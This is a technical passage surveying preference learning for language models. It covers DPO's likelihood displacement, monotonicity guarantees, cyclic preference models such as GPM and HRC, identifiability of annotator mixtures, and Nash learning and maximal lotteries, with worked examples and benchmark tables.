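1. A labeler chooses A. A's lead over B is w − 2w = −w, so training has to lower w to increase the lead.
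2. One gradient step on the Bradley–Terry loss, with a step size of 1, lowers w from 1 to 0.27.
3. A's score falls by 0.73 and B's falls by 1.46, twice as far.

A's lead has improved from −1 to −0.27, as it should after a vote for A, but A's score is lower than before.

We can add a response C that lacks the feature and whose score stays at 3. The table shows what happens if the policy produces each response with probability proportional to exp(score).

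| Response | Score before | Score after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | 1 | 0.27 | 9% | 6% |
| B (rejected) | 2 | 0.54 | 24% | 7% |
| C (not compared) | 3 | 3 | 67% | 87% |

C gains the most probability, although nobody voted for it. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the language model Pythia-410M, where probability concentrated on outputs that were already very likely.

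A's probability can rise even when its score falls. If C's score were 0.5, for example, A's probability would rise from 23% to 28%. In DPO, however, a response's log-ratio falls exactly when its probability does, because the reference policy stays fixed.

### Three possible guarantees

Bareilles and colleagues distinguish three things that a vote for A over B might guarantee:

- Pairwise monotonicity: A's lead over B does not shrink.
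- Individual-score monotonicity: A's score does not fall, and B's does not rise.
- Individual-probability monotonicity: A does not become less likely, and B does not become more likely.

Their main theorem establishes pairwise monotonicity for small changes to the data. Suppose training has reached a minimum of the loss, and developers add one comparison with a very small weight and retrain to the nearby minimum. The chosen response's lead then grows if four conditions hold:

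- The scores and the loss change smoothly with the model's parameters.
- The loss curves upwards in every direction around the original minimum.
- Small changes to the parameters can change the lead.
- A larger lead always lowers the loss on the new comparison.

DPO's loss meets the last condition. If the loss is also convex, which is possible with linear scores and a penalty on large weights, the guarantee holds for changes of any size.

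Large language models may never reach such a minimum, but a similar result holds for a single small training step. Let g_A be the list of numbers that say how strongly each parameter affects A's score, and g_B the same for B. A step on this comparison moves the parameters in the direction g_A − g_B, so

change in A's lead ∝ |g_A − g_B|²,

change in A's score ∝ |g_A|² − g_A · g_B.

The change in the lead is a square, so it cannot be negative. The change in A's score is negative if the two responses depend on the same parameters and B depends on them more strongly. For example, if g_A is 1 and g_B is 2, the lead changes by (1 − 2)² = 1 unit and A's score by 1 − 2 = −1 unit. The lead is guaranteed not to shrink only for small steps on one comparison at a time. A large step, or other comparisons in the same batch, could still shrink it.

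A's score will rise after retraining if training to raise one response's score never raises another response's score by more. Bareilles and colleagues consider this condition highly unlikely to hold for a language model, because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. A's probability is certain to rise if it rises relative to that of every other response, but the loss for a comparison of A and B includes only those two.

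### Which pairs cause the fall

The formula for A's score suggests that similar pairs should cause the most trouble, especially if the rejected response has more of what the two share. Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity with the same form. They add up the model's internal representations over the tokens of each response to get h_A and h_B, and calculate

h_A · h_B − |h_A|².

They ranked UltraFeedback pairs by this measure and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Chosen responses lost more probability in higher-scoring groups and gained probability in the lowest-scoring ones. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict these losses. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer.

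*From r to Q* (2024) argues that we should expect the likelihood of the chosen responses to fall whenever developers first fine-tune the model on them and use the result as the reference policy, because the chosen responses then resemble samples from the reference. Averaged over samples from the reference, the log-ratio of new to old probability is always negative unless the policy stays the same. For example, if the reference gives two responses 50% each and DPO changes this to 80% and 20%, the log-ratios are 0.47 and −0.92, which average −0.22. The fine-tuning cannot be the only cause, because Razin and colleagues also saw displacement in models that had skipped it.

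### Proposed fixes

Razin and colleagues tried removing the troublesome pairs. When they kept only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest similarity, adjusted for length, DPO no longer reduced refusals. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. They also kept all the data and added a supervised term to the loss, which directly trains the model to make good responses more likely. This prevented the drop too, but filtering raised refusal rates more.

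*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) also used a supervised term and found little decline in the likelihood of the chosen responses, but did not test whether it would have declined without that term. Filtering discards most of the data, and *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues for keeping difficult pairs and changing how the model trains on them. When the researchers trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, their method, MixDPO, outperformed two fixes that add a term to the loss.

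In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) changed the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. They proved that DPO's loss also fits a flawed version of the RLHF problem that penalises changes only to responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the best policy for that version gives the dataset's responses at most 37% of their reference probability. Their alternative, SquaredPO, in effect doubles β for a response whose probability has halved.

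Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared the trained model's summaries with those of the original model. The table shows how often GPT-4 judged the trained model's summary better.

| Passes through the data | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Under DPO, 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with only 4.21% under SquaredPO. Chosen responses still became less likely on average under SquaredPO, but by less than under DPO. SquaredPO prevented the damage from long training but barely improved on the original model, although Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings and did not tune them for SquaredPO.

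Researchers disagree about what to fix. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the problem to DPO's failure to account for responses outside the data, and adds a correction that acts mostly on unlikely tokens. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) treats pairs with a small margin separately. It is unclear whether these changes make models better overall. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants outperformed the original after correction for multiple tests.

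### Methods with weaker and stronger guarantees

IPO can violate even pairwise monotonicity, because its squared loss pulls the preferred response's lead towards a fixed target. If the target is 1 and A already leads B by 3, another vote for A pulls the lead down towards 1. IPO also does not prevent the chosen response's probability from falling, and Razin and colleagues observed this displacement with it too.

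At the other extreme, a model with a separate score for every response can satisfy all three guarantees. Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, studied a family of such models in which people can also say how much better one option is. An answer r might run from −1 (B is much better) to 1 (A is much better), with

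probability of r ∝ f(r) × exp(r × (score of A − score of B)),

where f describes the answers people give when A and B are equally good. If r can only be −1 or 1, and both are equally likely for equal options, this is the Bradley–Terry model with a different scale for the scores. A mild penalty keeps the scores close to zero.

They proved that A's score rises when people's answers favor A more strongly. A bounded answer scale also limits the effect of any single comparison, which protects against misclicks. Tournesol, a platform where volunteers compare videos, uses such a model. Bareilles and colleagues proved that A's score also rises relative to every other option's, so A's probability rises too.

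With graded answers, the guarantee applies to strengthening an existing answer or adding the strongest possible one. Adding the answer "A is slightly better" can still reduce A's lead if the model predicted "much better". *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) proves this for a related model that combines comparisons with ratings, where A's lead stays the same only if the new answer matches the model's prediction.

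These separate scores cannot generalise to new options. An option that nobody has compared keeps a score of zero, even if it closely resembles a popular one, and nearly every response a language model writes is new.

A compromise is to give each response a private feature alongside the shared ones. If A and B in the smallest example each have a private feature of size s, a vote for A changes A's score in proportion to s² + 1 − 2, so the score rises if s is greater than 1. In their 2025 paper, Fageot and colleagues proved that a model stays monotone if it scores each video by its channel plus a private part. In simulations, sharing information within channels greatly reduced the number of comparisons needed. But when they gave the options random features, monotonicity often failed if there were many more options than features, and a language model has far more possible responses than parameters.

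### What a trained model records about preferences

A DPO-trained model's probabilities do not directly show what people preferred. In the safety experiment, the data never ranked a harmful answer above a refusal, but the model refused less often after training. A more reliable measure of people's preferences is how the odds between two compared responses changed from the reference policy to the trained model.

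As the comparison with KTO showed, DPO can also leave the rejected response more likely than the chosen one if the reference policy strongly favors the rejected one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that the model ranks a pair correctly if DPO's loss on it is at most 0.6 and the reference policy already makes the chosen response at least as likely as the rejected one.

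A fall in probability can also be correct. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO makes a response more likely when it wins more often than the current model predicts. If the model predicts that a response will win 80% of its comparisons but it wins only 60%, the response's probability should fall, even though it wins most of them.

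Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, studied DPO with a separate score for each response, so that responses share no parameters. Even then, adding a new person who ranks a response first can make that response less likely, although moving it up in an existing person's ranking never does. They found an example in CoVal, an OpenAI dataset in which about 17 people ranked four responses to each prompt. With β = 0.1 and the language model Mistral Nemo as the reference, adding one person cut the probability of that person's favorite from 87% to 27%. The new ranking also compared the other three responses with one another, which helped a rival more than the favorite.

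That example depends on a reference policy that gives nearly all its probability to one response. Holliday and colleagues found only negligible effects of this kind with a uniform reference. When they used the language models' own probabilities as the reference, adding someone's ranking made that person's first choice less likely or last choice more likely in 14% to 20% of the prompts where one person's ranking could noticeably change the result. Nearly all of these reversals also appeared when they trained real models with DPO.

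Fageot and colleagues warn that people who notice such effects may withhold their preferences or vote tactically. In the smallest example, a labeler could raise A's score by voting for B.

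## Preference models that can represent cycles

Unlike Bradley–Terry, several newer preference models can represent cycles. They differ in how much computation they need and in whether they attribute a cycle to the responses or to the people who compared them.

### Reading both responses together

A pairwise preference model takes the prompt and both responses as one input and predicts which response people will choose. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* describes two common designs. One adds a small classifier to a language model. The other prompts a language model to act as an expert summary rater, shows it two summaries, and reads the preference from the score of a single output token. Because each pair gets its own prediction, a pairwise model can represent any pattern of preferences, including a cycle in which each response beats the next 90% of the time.

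This freedom is expensive. A reward model processes 100 responses in 100 passes, while a pairwise model needs 4,950 passes to compare every pair.

A pairwise model's predictions can also change with the order of the responses. It might give A a 70% chance of being preferred when A comes first, but only 40% when B comes first. Language models process text from left to right and encode position, so swapping the responses changes the computation. Developers shuffle the order during training, but the outputs still depend heavily on it. Averaging the two orders removes the inconsistency (A gets 55% in this example) but doubles the number of forward passes.

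### One vector for each response

The General Preference Model (GPM), from the same paper, gives each response a list of numbers instead of a single reward. In the smallest version, each response has two numbers, x and y, which place it on a plane. The score for A over B is

s(A over B) = x(A) × y(B) − y(A) × x(B),

and the probability of choosing A is σ(s), so s is the log-odds. Swapping A and B only changes the sign of s, a property called skew-symmetry, so the model gives consistent answers in both orders.

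We can get a cycle by placing three responses 120 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1, with A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87).

1. A over B: 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87.
2. B over C: (−0.5) × (−0.87) − 0.87 × (−0.5) = 0.87.
3. C over A: (−0.5) × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87.

Each response therefore beats the next 70% of the time. On this circle, the score is the sine of the angle from the first response to the second, so a response beats everything less than half a turn ahead of it and loses to everything less than half a turn behind. The full model also multiplies the score by a factor that depends on the prompt. A factor of 2.5 would produce the 90% cycle.

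The formula includes Bradley–Terry as a special case. If every response has the vector (reward, 1), the score for A over B is A's reward minus B's reward.

For more complicated patterns, the model uses several planes and adds up their scores. The paper proves that, with enough planes, the model can reproduce any log-odds among a finite set of responses. It still needs only one pass per response, because the comparisons afterwards are simple arithmetic.

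### Adding a reward to the cyclic term

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, proposed the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC), which combines both approaches:

s(A over B) = r(A) − r(B) + GPM score of A over B.

The reward represents the overall ranking and the GPM term represents cycles, following the split of log-odds into transitive and cyclic parts described earlier.

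The main argument for HRC is that a single-plane GPM cannot represent a response D that beats every member of a cycle. The members of the cycle have to surround the center, but D can only beat responses less than half a turn ahead of it. HRC solves this by giving D a higher reward.

GPM can also solve it with a second plane. We keep A, B and C on the circle in the first plane and put D at the center, where it scores zero against all of them. In the second plane, we put A, B and C at the same point and D a quarter turn behind. The second plane has no effect on the cycle, and D beats each of the three with a score of 1, which means it wins 73% of the time.

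Huang and colleagues claim that however many planes GPM has, there is some cycle it cannot represent together with a D that beats every member. Their proof places the cycle in the same positions on every plane and shows that D cannot then beat all its members. This rules out one arrangement of the vectors, but the two-plane arrangement above represents the same kind of cycle with a D that does beat them all.

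A different example supports the claim if the model has to match choice rates exactly. Suppose five responses are arranged in a circle, and each beats the next two 90% of the time and loses to the other two just as often. GPM needs two planes to match these rates, and the five vectors must then add up to zero. The scores of any sixth response against the five therefore also add up to zero, so it cannot beat all five. Adding a third plane or HRC's reward would solve this.

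Huang and colleagues note that HRC is itself a GPM with two extra numbers per response, one of them a constant. A slightly larger GPM can therefore represent the same patterns, but HRC is more compact and may make an overall ranking easier to learn.

The two parts of HRC do not cleanly separate rankings from cycles, because the GPM term can also rank responses. It is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero. In one trained model, they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). A response could have a mean GPM score as high as 0.53 against responses with that average, when the maximum for a single pair is 1 before scaling. The size of the GPM term therefore does not measure how cyclic people's preferences are.

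### Mixtures of transitive rewards

GPM and HRC store a cycle as a property of the responses. A mixture model instead assumes several types of people, each with an ordinary reward:

P(A over B) = p₁ × σ(r₁(A) − r₁(B)) + p₂ × σ(r₂(A) − r₂(B)) + …

Here p₁ is the share of the first type and r₁ is its reward. The types can also stand for criteria, if people sometimes judge by accuracy and sometimes by brevity.

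Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal represent three equal groups, and each group gives its first choice a reward of 6, its second 3 and its third 0. Ana's and Cal's groups choose A over B 95% of the time, and Ben's almost never does. Together, the three groups choose A over B 64% of the time. They choose B over C and C over A at the same rate, so the mixture reproduces their cycle.

Mixtures can only produce weak cycles, because the triangle inequality limits the average of the three rates around a cycle to 67%. GPM's 70% cycle exceeds this limit. A strong cycle can therefore rule out a mixture of this kind, but a weak cycle is compatible with both models.

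If the mixture is correct, a developer who knows a user's type can rank the responses for that user, but GPM would predict the same cycle for everyone.

### Whether comparisons can reveal the mixture

A model is identifiable if perfect knowledge of the choice rates would determine its parameters. Mixtures are not always identifiable. Suppose half of a group ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50. The same happens in a second group spread evenly over all six possible rankings. Asking people for their favorite of the three would distinguish the two groups, because nobody in the first group would pick B, but a third of the second would.

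Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that binary comparisons are not enough to identify hidden types of annotator. Raheja and Pochhi state without qualification that identification requires rankings of at least three responses.

That is too strong if we can assume more about the types. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that pairwise choice rates identify a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models over at least five options, except in rare special cases. In one such case, both types have the same rewards, so any split between them fits the choice rates.

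Five options can be enough when four are not because they provide more rates than there are unknowns. With five options, there are nine unknowns (four reward differences for each of the two types, plus one share), and the ten pairs provide ten rates. With four options, there are seven unknowns but only six rates.

These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Zhang and colleagues assume that there are exactly two types, that each follows Bradley–Terry perfectly, and that the choice rates for every pair are known. We made none of these assumptions in the example with opposite rankings. Alignment data are also too sparse to provide those rates, so a fitted mixture depends heavily on its assumptions about how many types exist and how their rewards relate to features of the text.

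Richer answers make identification easier. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) studied a mixture of two types of people who follow the Luce model of rankings. With at least four options, the mixture can be identified if people name their top three in order, or if they choose from menus of two, three and four options.

Another solution is to record which answers came from the same person. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of estimators covering most practical methods, anonymous comparisons cannot show how much the reward difference between two responses varies across people. Pairs of choices by the same person can show this variation.

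Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, give a simple formula for a related quantity. Count a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as −1, and let τ be the variance between people's average answers. Then

τ = 2 × (disagreement between two people − disagreement between one person's repeated answers).

For example, if two annotators disagree 40% of the time but the same annotator, asked twice, gives different answers 15% of the time, τ is 0.5. If both rates are 40%, τ is zero and the disagreement does not come from lasting differences between people. The formula assumes that repeated answers are independent given a person's preferences, so annotators who remember their first answer would inflate τ.

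If the interface forces a choice between A and B, even repeated answers cannot distinguish an annotator who sees no difference from one with a weak, changeable preference. Saravanan and colleagues show that letting people abstain reveals how common such cases are.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, studied a one-layer transformer that predicts a new person's next choice from earlier ones. For some people, its predictions stay wrong however many choices it is given, but adding response times solves the problem. They conclude that binary choices cannot support this kind of adaptation. But the limit comes from the simplified transformer they analysed, because each person in their setup follows Bradley–Terry with a reward linear in known features, and ordinary logistic regression could recover that reward from enough varied choices.

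### Tests on constructed cycles

To test GPM on cycles, *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* built four datasets from UltraFeedback, in which an AI judge had rated each response for instruction-following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. The researchers looked for sets of three responses whose ratings form a cycle when the criterion changes between pairs. In their example, A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and C beats A on honesty.

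GPM reached 100% accuracy on all four datasets. Bradley–Terry reached about 62% on three of them and 50% on the fourth. The paper compares this to random guessing, but a scalar reward could reach at most 67%, because no single ranking can get more than two of the three pairs in a cycle right.

The result confirms that GPM can learn a cycle, but not that people have cyclic preferences. No person or AI judge gave cyclic answers here. On honesty alone, the example has a clear ranking of C, A, B. A model given the criterion for each pair could predict all three labels with two ordinary rewards, one for honesty and one for helpfulness.

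The constructed cycles are also stronger than any that a mixture of people with transitive preferences could create, because each pair always has the same winner. They resemble the choices of a single person who changes criteria in a fixed way from pair to pair. The paper presents further UltraFeedback examples as cycles without a change of criteria, but they are too few to show how common such cycles are.

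The test was also easy because the datasets had only 216 to 363 instances, the models trained on them for 50 passes, and accuracy was measured on the training dataset, although on different pairs.

Huang and colleagues used the same method but added a fourth response that beat the other three on all the chosen criteria. The models first learned to recognise this response, which raised accuracy from about 50% to 75%. HRC and a GPM with two planes then learned the cycle, but a GPM with one plane did not. HRC finished the first stage faster than the two-plane GPM and ended with higher accuracy. This supports the argument that a separate reward makes such patterns easier to learn, at least when researchers build them into the data.

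### Gains on standard benchmarks

Both papers also tested their models on RewardBench, which checks whether a model picks the better of two responses. Huang and colleagues added RewardBench 2, where the model usually picks the best of four. The table shows average accuracy, using the best-performing size of GPM and HRC in each test.

| Benchmark and base model | Tested by | Bradley–Terry | GPM | HRC |
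|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma-2B-it | *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* | 74.9% | 82.3% | Not tested |
| RewardBench, Gemma-2B-it | Huang and colleagues | 79.8% | 81.0% | 82.2% |
| RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B | *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* | 90.6% | 91.9% | Not tested |
| RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B | Huang and colleagues | 90.5% | 91.1% | 92.0% |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma-2B-it | Huang and colleagues | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
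| RewardBench 2, Llama-3.1-8B | Huang and colleagues | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

The largest gain mostly disappeared when Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison. With Gemma-2B-it, the original paper reported that GPM beat Bradley–Terry by 5.6 points with two planes and 7.4 with three. Huang and colleagues found a gap of only 1.0 with two planes. GPM's accuracy was about the same in both papers, but Bradley–Terry's was nearly five points higher in the second.

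The training loss may explain part of the difference. The original paper divided GPM's scores by 0.1 in the loss but lists no such factor for Bradley–Terry. Huang and colleagues used the same factor for all the models.

On RewardBench 2, HRC reportedly scored 1.23 points higher than the best GPM and 1.70 points higher than Bradley–Terry. GPM did not reliably improve on Bradley–Terry on this benchmark. It scored lower in three of the four comparisons, although once by only 0.02 points.

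None of these gains shows that representing cycles helped. RewardBench pairs one better response with one worse response for each prompt, so its labels cannot form a cycle. RewardBench 2 separates correct responses from incorrect ones. In principle, a scalar reward could score 100% on both. The cyclic term might still help a model handle inconsistent training data, but the benchmarks do not test this.

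Extra flexibility is another possible explanation. GPM and HRC have several outputs per response and a factor that depends on the prompt, while the Bradley–Terry model has one output. A fairer comparison would give a scalar reward model similar additions while keeping its preferences transitive.

Small design choices mattered about as much as the choice of model. When Huang and colleagues replaced HRC's prompt-dependent factor with a constant, accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.14 points for the best Gemma version, which was almost all of its gain over GPM. The same change raised accuracy by 0.37 points for the larger version built on Llama.

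Huang and colleagues also cite HRC's results on "Ties", the part of RewardBench 2 in which several answers are equally correct. With Gemma, HRC scored 39.2%, the best GPM 38.2% and Bradley–Terry 37.3%. Ties has only 102 prompts, so these scores correspond to 40, 39 and 38 correct results. With Llama, HRC led both other models by one prompt.

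## Choosing how a model should answer when no answer beats all others

A preference model can record that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but this doesn't determine which response a language model should give. If it always gives the same one, most people would prefer one of the others. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) therefore seeks a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, instead of seeking the highest-scoring response.

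### A policy that no rival can beat

Two policies answer the same prompt, and a judge, usually a pairwise preference model, picks the better response. If P(π over π′) is the rate at which policy π wins against policy π′, Nash learning solves

max over π of min over π′ of P(π over π′).

Each policy π has a rival that does best against it, and we choose the π that wins most often against its own strongest rival. A rival can always copy π and win half the time, so no policy can guarantee a win rate above 50%. With a finite set of responses, some policy always guarantees exactly 50%. This is the Nash policy, named after the Nash equilibrium in game theory, where neither player can gain by changing strategy.

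Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 70%. The Nash policy produces A with probability 1/7, B with probability 2/7 and C with probability 4/7. To verify this, we calculate how often each response beats the mixture, giving a response a 50% chance against itself:

- A wins 1/7 × 0.5 + 2/7 × 0.9 + 4/7 × 0.3 = 0.5.
- B wins 1/7 × 0.1 + 2/7 × 0.5 + 4/7 × 0.6 = 0.5.
- C wins 1/7 × 0.7 + 2/7 × 0.4 + 4/7 × 0.5 = 0.5.

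Any rival policy is some mixture of A, B and C, so it also wins exactly half the time.

In a cycle of three responses, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, measured as the winner's lead over 50%. B beats C by 10 points, C beats A by 20 and A beats B by 40, so A, B and C are chosen in the ratio 1 to 2 to 4.

With equal sampling, a Bradley–Terry reward would rank A first, because A has the highest average win rate (60%, against 55% for C and 35% for B). But the Nash policy produces A least often. If it produced A more often and B less often, a policy that always produced C would beat it.

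Developers usually penalise both policies for moving away from the reference policy. The objective becomes P(π over π′) − τ × (distance of π) + τ × (distance of π′), where τ sets the weight of the penalty and distance is the KL divergence from the reference policy. This version has exactly one equilibrium.

### When the Nash policy gives more than one answer

If one response beats every other by majority, the Nash policy produces only that response. In the earlier example with twenty labelers, A beat both B and C with 55% of the vote, so a policy that always produces A wins at least half the time against any rival. A rival that produces A with probability p wins against this policy 0.5p + 0.45(1 − p) of the time, which is below 0.5 unless p is 1. The Nash policy therefore always produces A, although a Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first.

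Liu and colleagues proved that, whenever no pair is exactly tied, the Nash policy mixes several responses if and only if no response beats all the others. A cycle alone does not make the policy mix, since a response outside the cycle may still beat all the others, as in their earlier example. The policy can also leave out part of a cycle. In one of their examples, four responses form a cycle, but the Nash policy produces three of them equally often and never produces the fourth, which would win only 44% of the time against that mixture.

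They present this mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences without a penalty term. They also prove that, under the Luce model of rankings, a response that beats all others becomes rare as the number of responses n grows. The chance of such a winner shrinks roughly like 1/√n with three labelers, and the rate approaches 1/n with many labelers. Like their theorem on cycles, this result has the weakness that it keeps the panel of labelers fixed while adding responses. A Nash policy trained on the whole population's choice rates would produce only the response with the highest Luce weight.

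Even when the Nash policy mixes responses, its probabilities need not match the share of people who rank each response first. Suppose 45% of people rank three responses A, B, C, another 30% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 25% rank them C, A, B. Then 70% of people prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 55% prefer C to A. The Nash policy produces A 50% of the time, B 10% and C 40%, so it produces C four times as often as B even though more people rank B first.

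Small changes in the population can also have large effects. If the three groups make up 49%, 27% and 24% of the population, the policy produces C 46% of the time, but at 51%, 26% and 23%, A beats both other answers and the policy never produces C. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports similar sensitivity to changes in the mix of users, and proposes optimising for the worst case over a set of plausible populations.

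Another objection is that a user who asks the same question twice may get different answers. Language models already sample their answers at random, which hardly matters for a poem but is harder to defend for advice on a moral question. With Ana, Ben and Cal, the Nash policy produces each response a third of the time, so each of them gets their favorite only a third of the time. A policy that took into account who was asking could give each of them their favorite every time.

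### The same rule in voting theory

Voting theorists studied this problem long before language models existed. They call a probability distribution over options a lottery. A lottery is maximal if no other lottery beats it by majority margin, averaged over the options the two lotteries draw. Germain Kreweras described the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls a policy with this property the von Neumann winner.

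In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) proved that Nash learning without a penalty produces a maximal lottery, even if indifferent people choose at random. They then trained Gemma 2 2B to name a favorite color, using 2,048 simulated comparisons. In one population, 40% ranked the colors red, green, blue and 60% ranked them blue, red, green. The model trained with RLHF almost always answered red, while the model trained with SPO, a Nash method, almost always answered blue. When the researchers removed green from the options, the RLHF model switched to blue. In another population, three equal groups formed a Condorcet cycle. The SPO model named each color about a third of the time, while the RLHF model always named green, although no color had more support than the others.

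Maximal lotteries also handle near-copies well. If we add an exact copy of C to the 90%, 60% and 70% example, the Nash policy still produces A with probability 1/7 and B with probability 2/7, and the two copies of C share the remaining 4/7. In a Bradley–Terry fit, however, C overtakes A, because A's average win rate falls from 60% to 50% while each copy of C averages 53%.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues also say that maximal lotteries satisfy a probabilistic form of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Adding a response that the policy never produces leaves the other probabilities unchanged. But adding a response that completes a cycle can change them a lot. With only A and B available, the Nash policy always produces A. Adding C cuts A to 1/7 and raises B from zero to 2/7, although nobody's preference between A and B has changed. The result of training can therefore depend on which responses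 the policy generated.

Halpern and colleagues call Nash learning's guarantee for people's average value optimal. The guarantee covers the worst case, so the policy doesn't always pick the response with the highest average value. In the earlier example, where 70% of people slightly favored A and 30% strongly favored B, the Nash policy would always produce A, although B had the higher average value.

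### Finding the equilibrium through self-play

Training each new policy to beat the last one can fail to find a Nash policy. In the example, this goes in circles, because always producing A loses to always producing C, which loses to always producing B, which loses to always producing A. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) applied Nash learning to image generators in *Towards General Preference Alignment* and took smaller steps to avoid such instability.

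A common update raises or lowers each response's probability according to its win rate against the current policy:

new π(y) ∝ π(y) × exp(η × P(y over π)),

where η sets the size of the step. If the policy starts with equal probabilities, A wins 57% of the time against it, B 40% and C 53%. One step with η = 1 changes the probabilities to 36%, 30% and 34%. This first step favors A, as RLHF would, and moves A away from its equilibrium share of 1/7. Only when A becomes more common does C gain from beating it.

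The policy can keep circling the equilibrium in this way, so the usual guarantee covers the average of the policies from all rounds, not the last policy, but developers normally deploy a single model.

The main methods carry out the update differently:

- SPO uses a response's win rate against the policy's other samples as the reward for ordinary reinforcement learning.
- SPPO samples several responses, estimates their win rates, and trains the policy so that the log-ratio of new to old probability matches η × (win rate − 1/2).
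- INPO compares two sampled responses at a time, so it needs to know only which one won. It keeps the new policy close to both the previous policy and the original reference.
- Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), in its practical form, repeats DPO on fresh samples and uses the latest policy as the new reference each time.
- DSPPO, from Huang and colleagues, changes the judge during training. With their main setting, the first round doubles the reward part of their preference model and ignores the cyclic part, which later rounds gradually restore.

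These methods need more compute than DPO on a fixed dataset because every round requires new responses and new judgments. SPPO needs especially large amounts with a pairwise judge, which has to compare every pair of sampled responses.

Researchers have also proved that the last policy converges under some conditions. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* proved this for an algorithm that keeps the penalty and has the policy compete against a blend of itself and the initial policy. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removed the penalty. With its method, the error eventually shrinks by a constant factor each round, provided that some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. That condition fails whenever one response beats all the others, and it is unlikely to hold for language models because most possible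 strings of text are poor answers.

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies a simple form of self-play that is equivalent to running IPO on fresh samples. It proves that this method converges, but also identifies a possible source of instability and proposes a more stable version called Nash Prox. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) addresses the risk that a policy that learns only from its own samples will never try a good but unlikely response. It adds a second policy that searches for such responses.

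### What the training experiments show

Zeng and colleagues report that in the original experiment on summaries, a model trained with Nash learning beat one trained with RLHF 59.8% of the time. More recent studies mostly use benchmarks in which a language model judges the answers.

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) reimplemented DNO in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. In each round, the model wrote five responses to each prompt and GPT-4o wrote a sixth. GPT-4o then rated all six from 0 to 6, and the researchers trained the model on pairs of responses with clearly different ratings. The table shows win rates against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, statistically adjusted for response length, for models based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with the 70B model for comparison.

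| Model | Win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Original 8B model | 31.7% | 2,237 |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | 37.0% | 2,173 |
| DNO, first round | 39.0% | 3,281 |
| DNO, third round | 45.3% | 3,786 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 41.4% | 1,873 |

With Mistral 7B, three rounds raised the win rate from 6.8% to 18.4%, but answers became more than five times as long. GPT-4o both rated the training responses and judged the benchmark, so the models may have learned its particular preferences. When Llama 3.1 70B rated the training responses instead, the 8B model kept 62% of its gain. The researchers ran each configuration only once.

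Cycles cannot explain these gains, because each response got a single rating and so the training pairs for a prompt could never form a cycle. Fresh samples and GPT-4o's responses are more likely explanations. In a separate set of runs, three variants of DNO, including one without GPT-4o's responses, scored 6 to 10 points lower than the full method. The comparison with DPO also changes several things at once. Tsai and colleagues also tried DPO on fresh samples, and it ended up scoring below the original model, but they barely tuned it and draw no conclusion from the result.

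Liu and colleagues proved that if people's choices fit Bradley–Terry and the penalty is negligible, RLHF and Nash learning both learn to produce the same single response. If Nash learning still gives better results in such cases, the cause must be something other than its ability to handle cyclic preferences.

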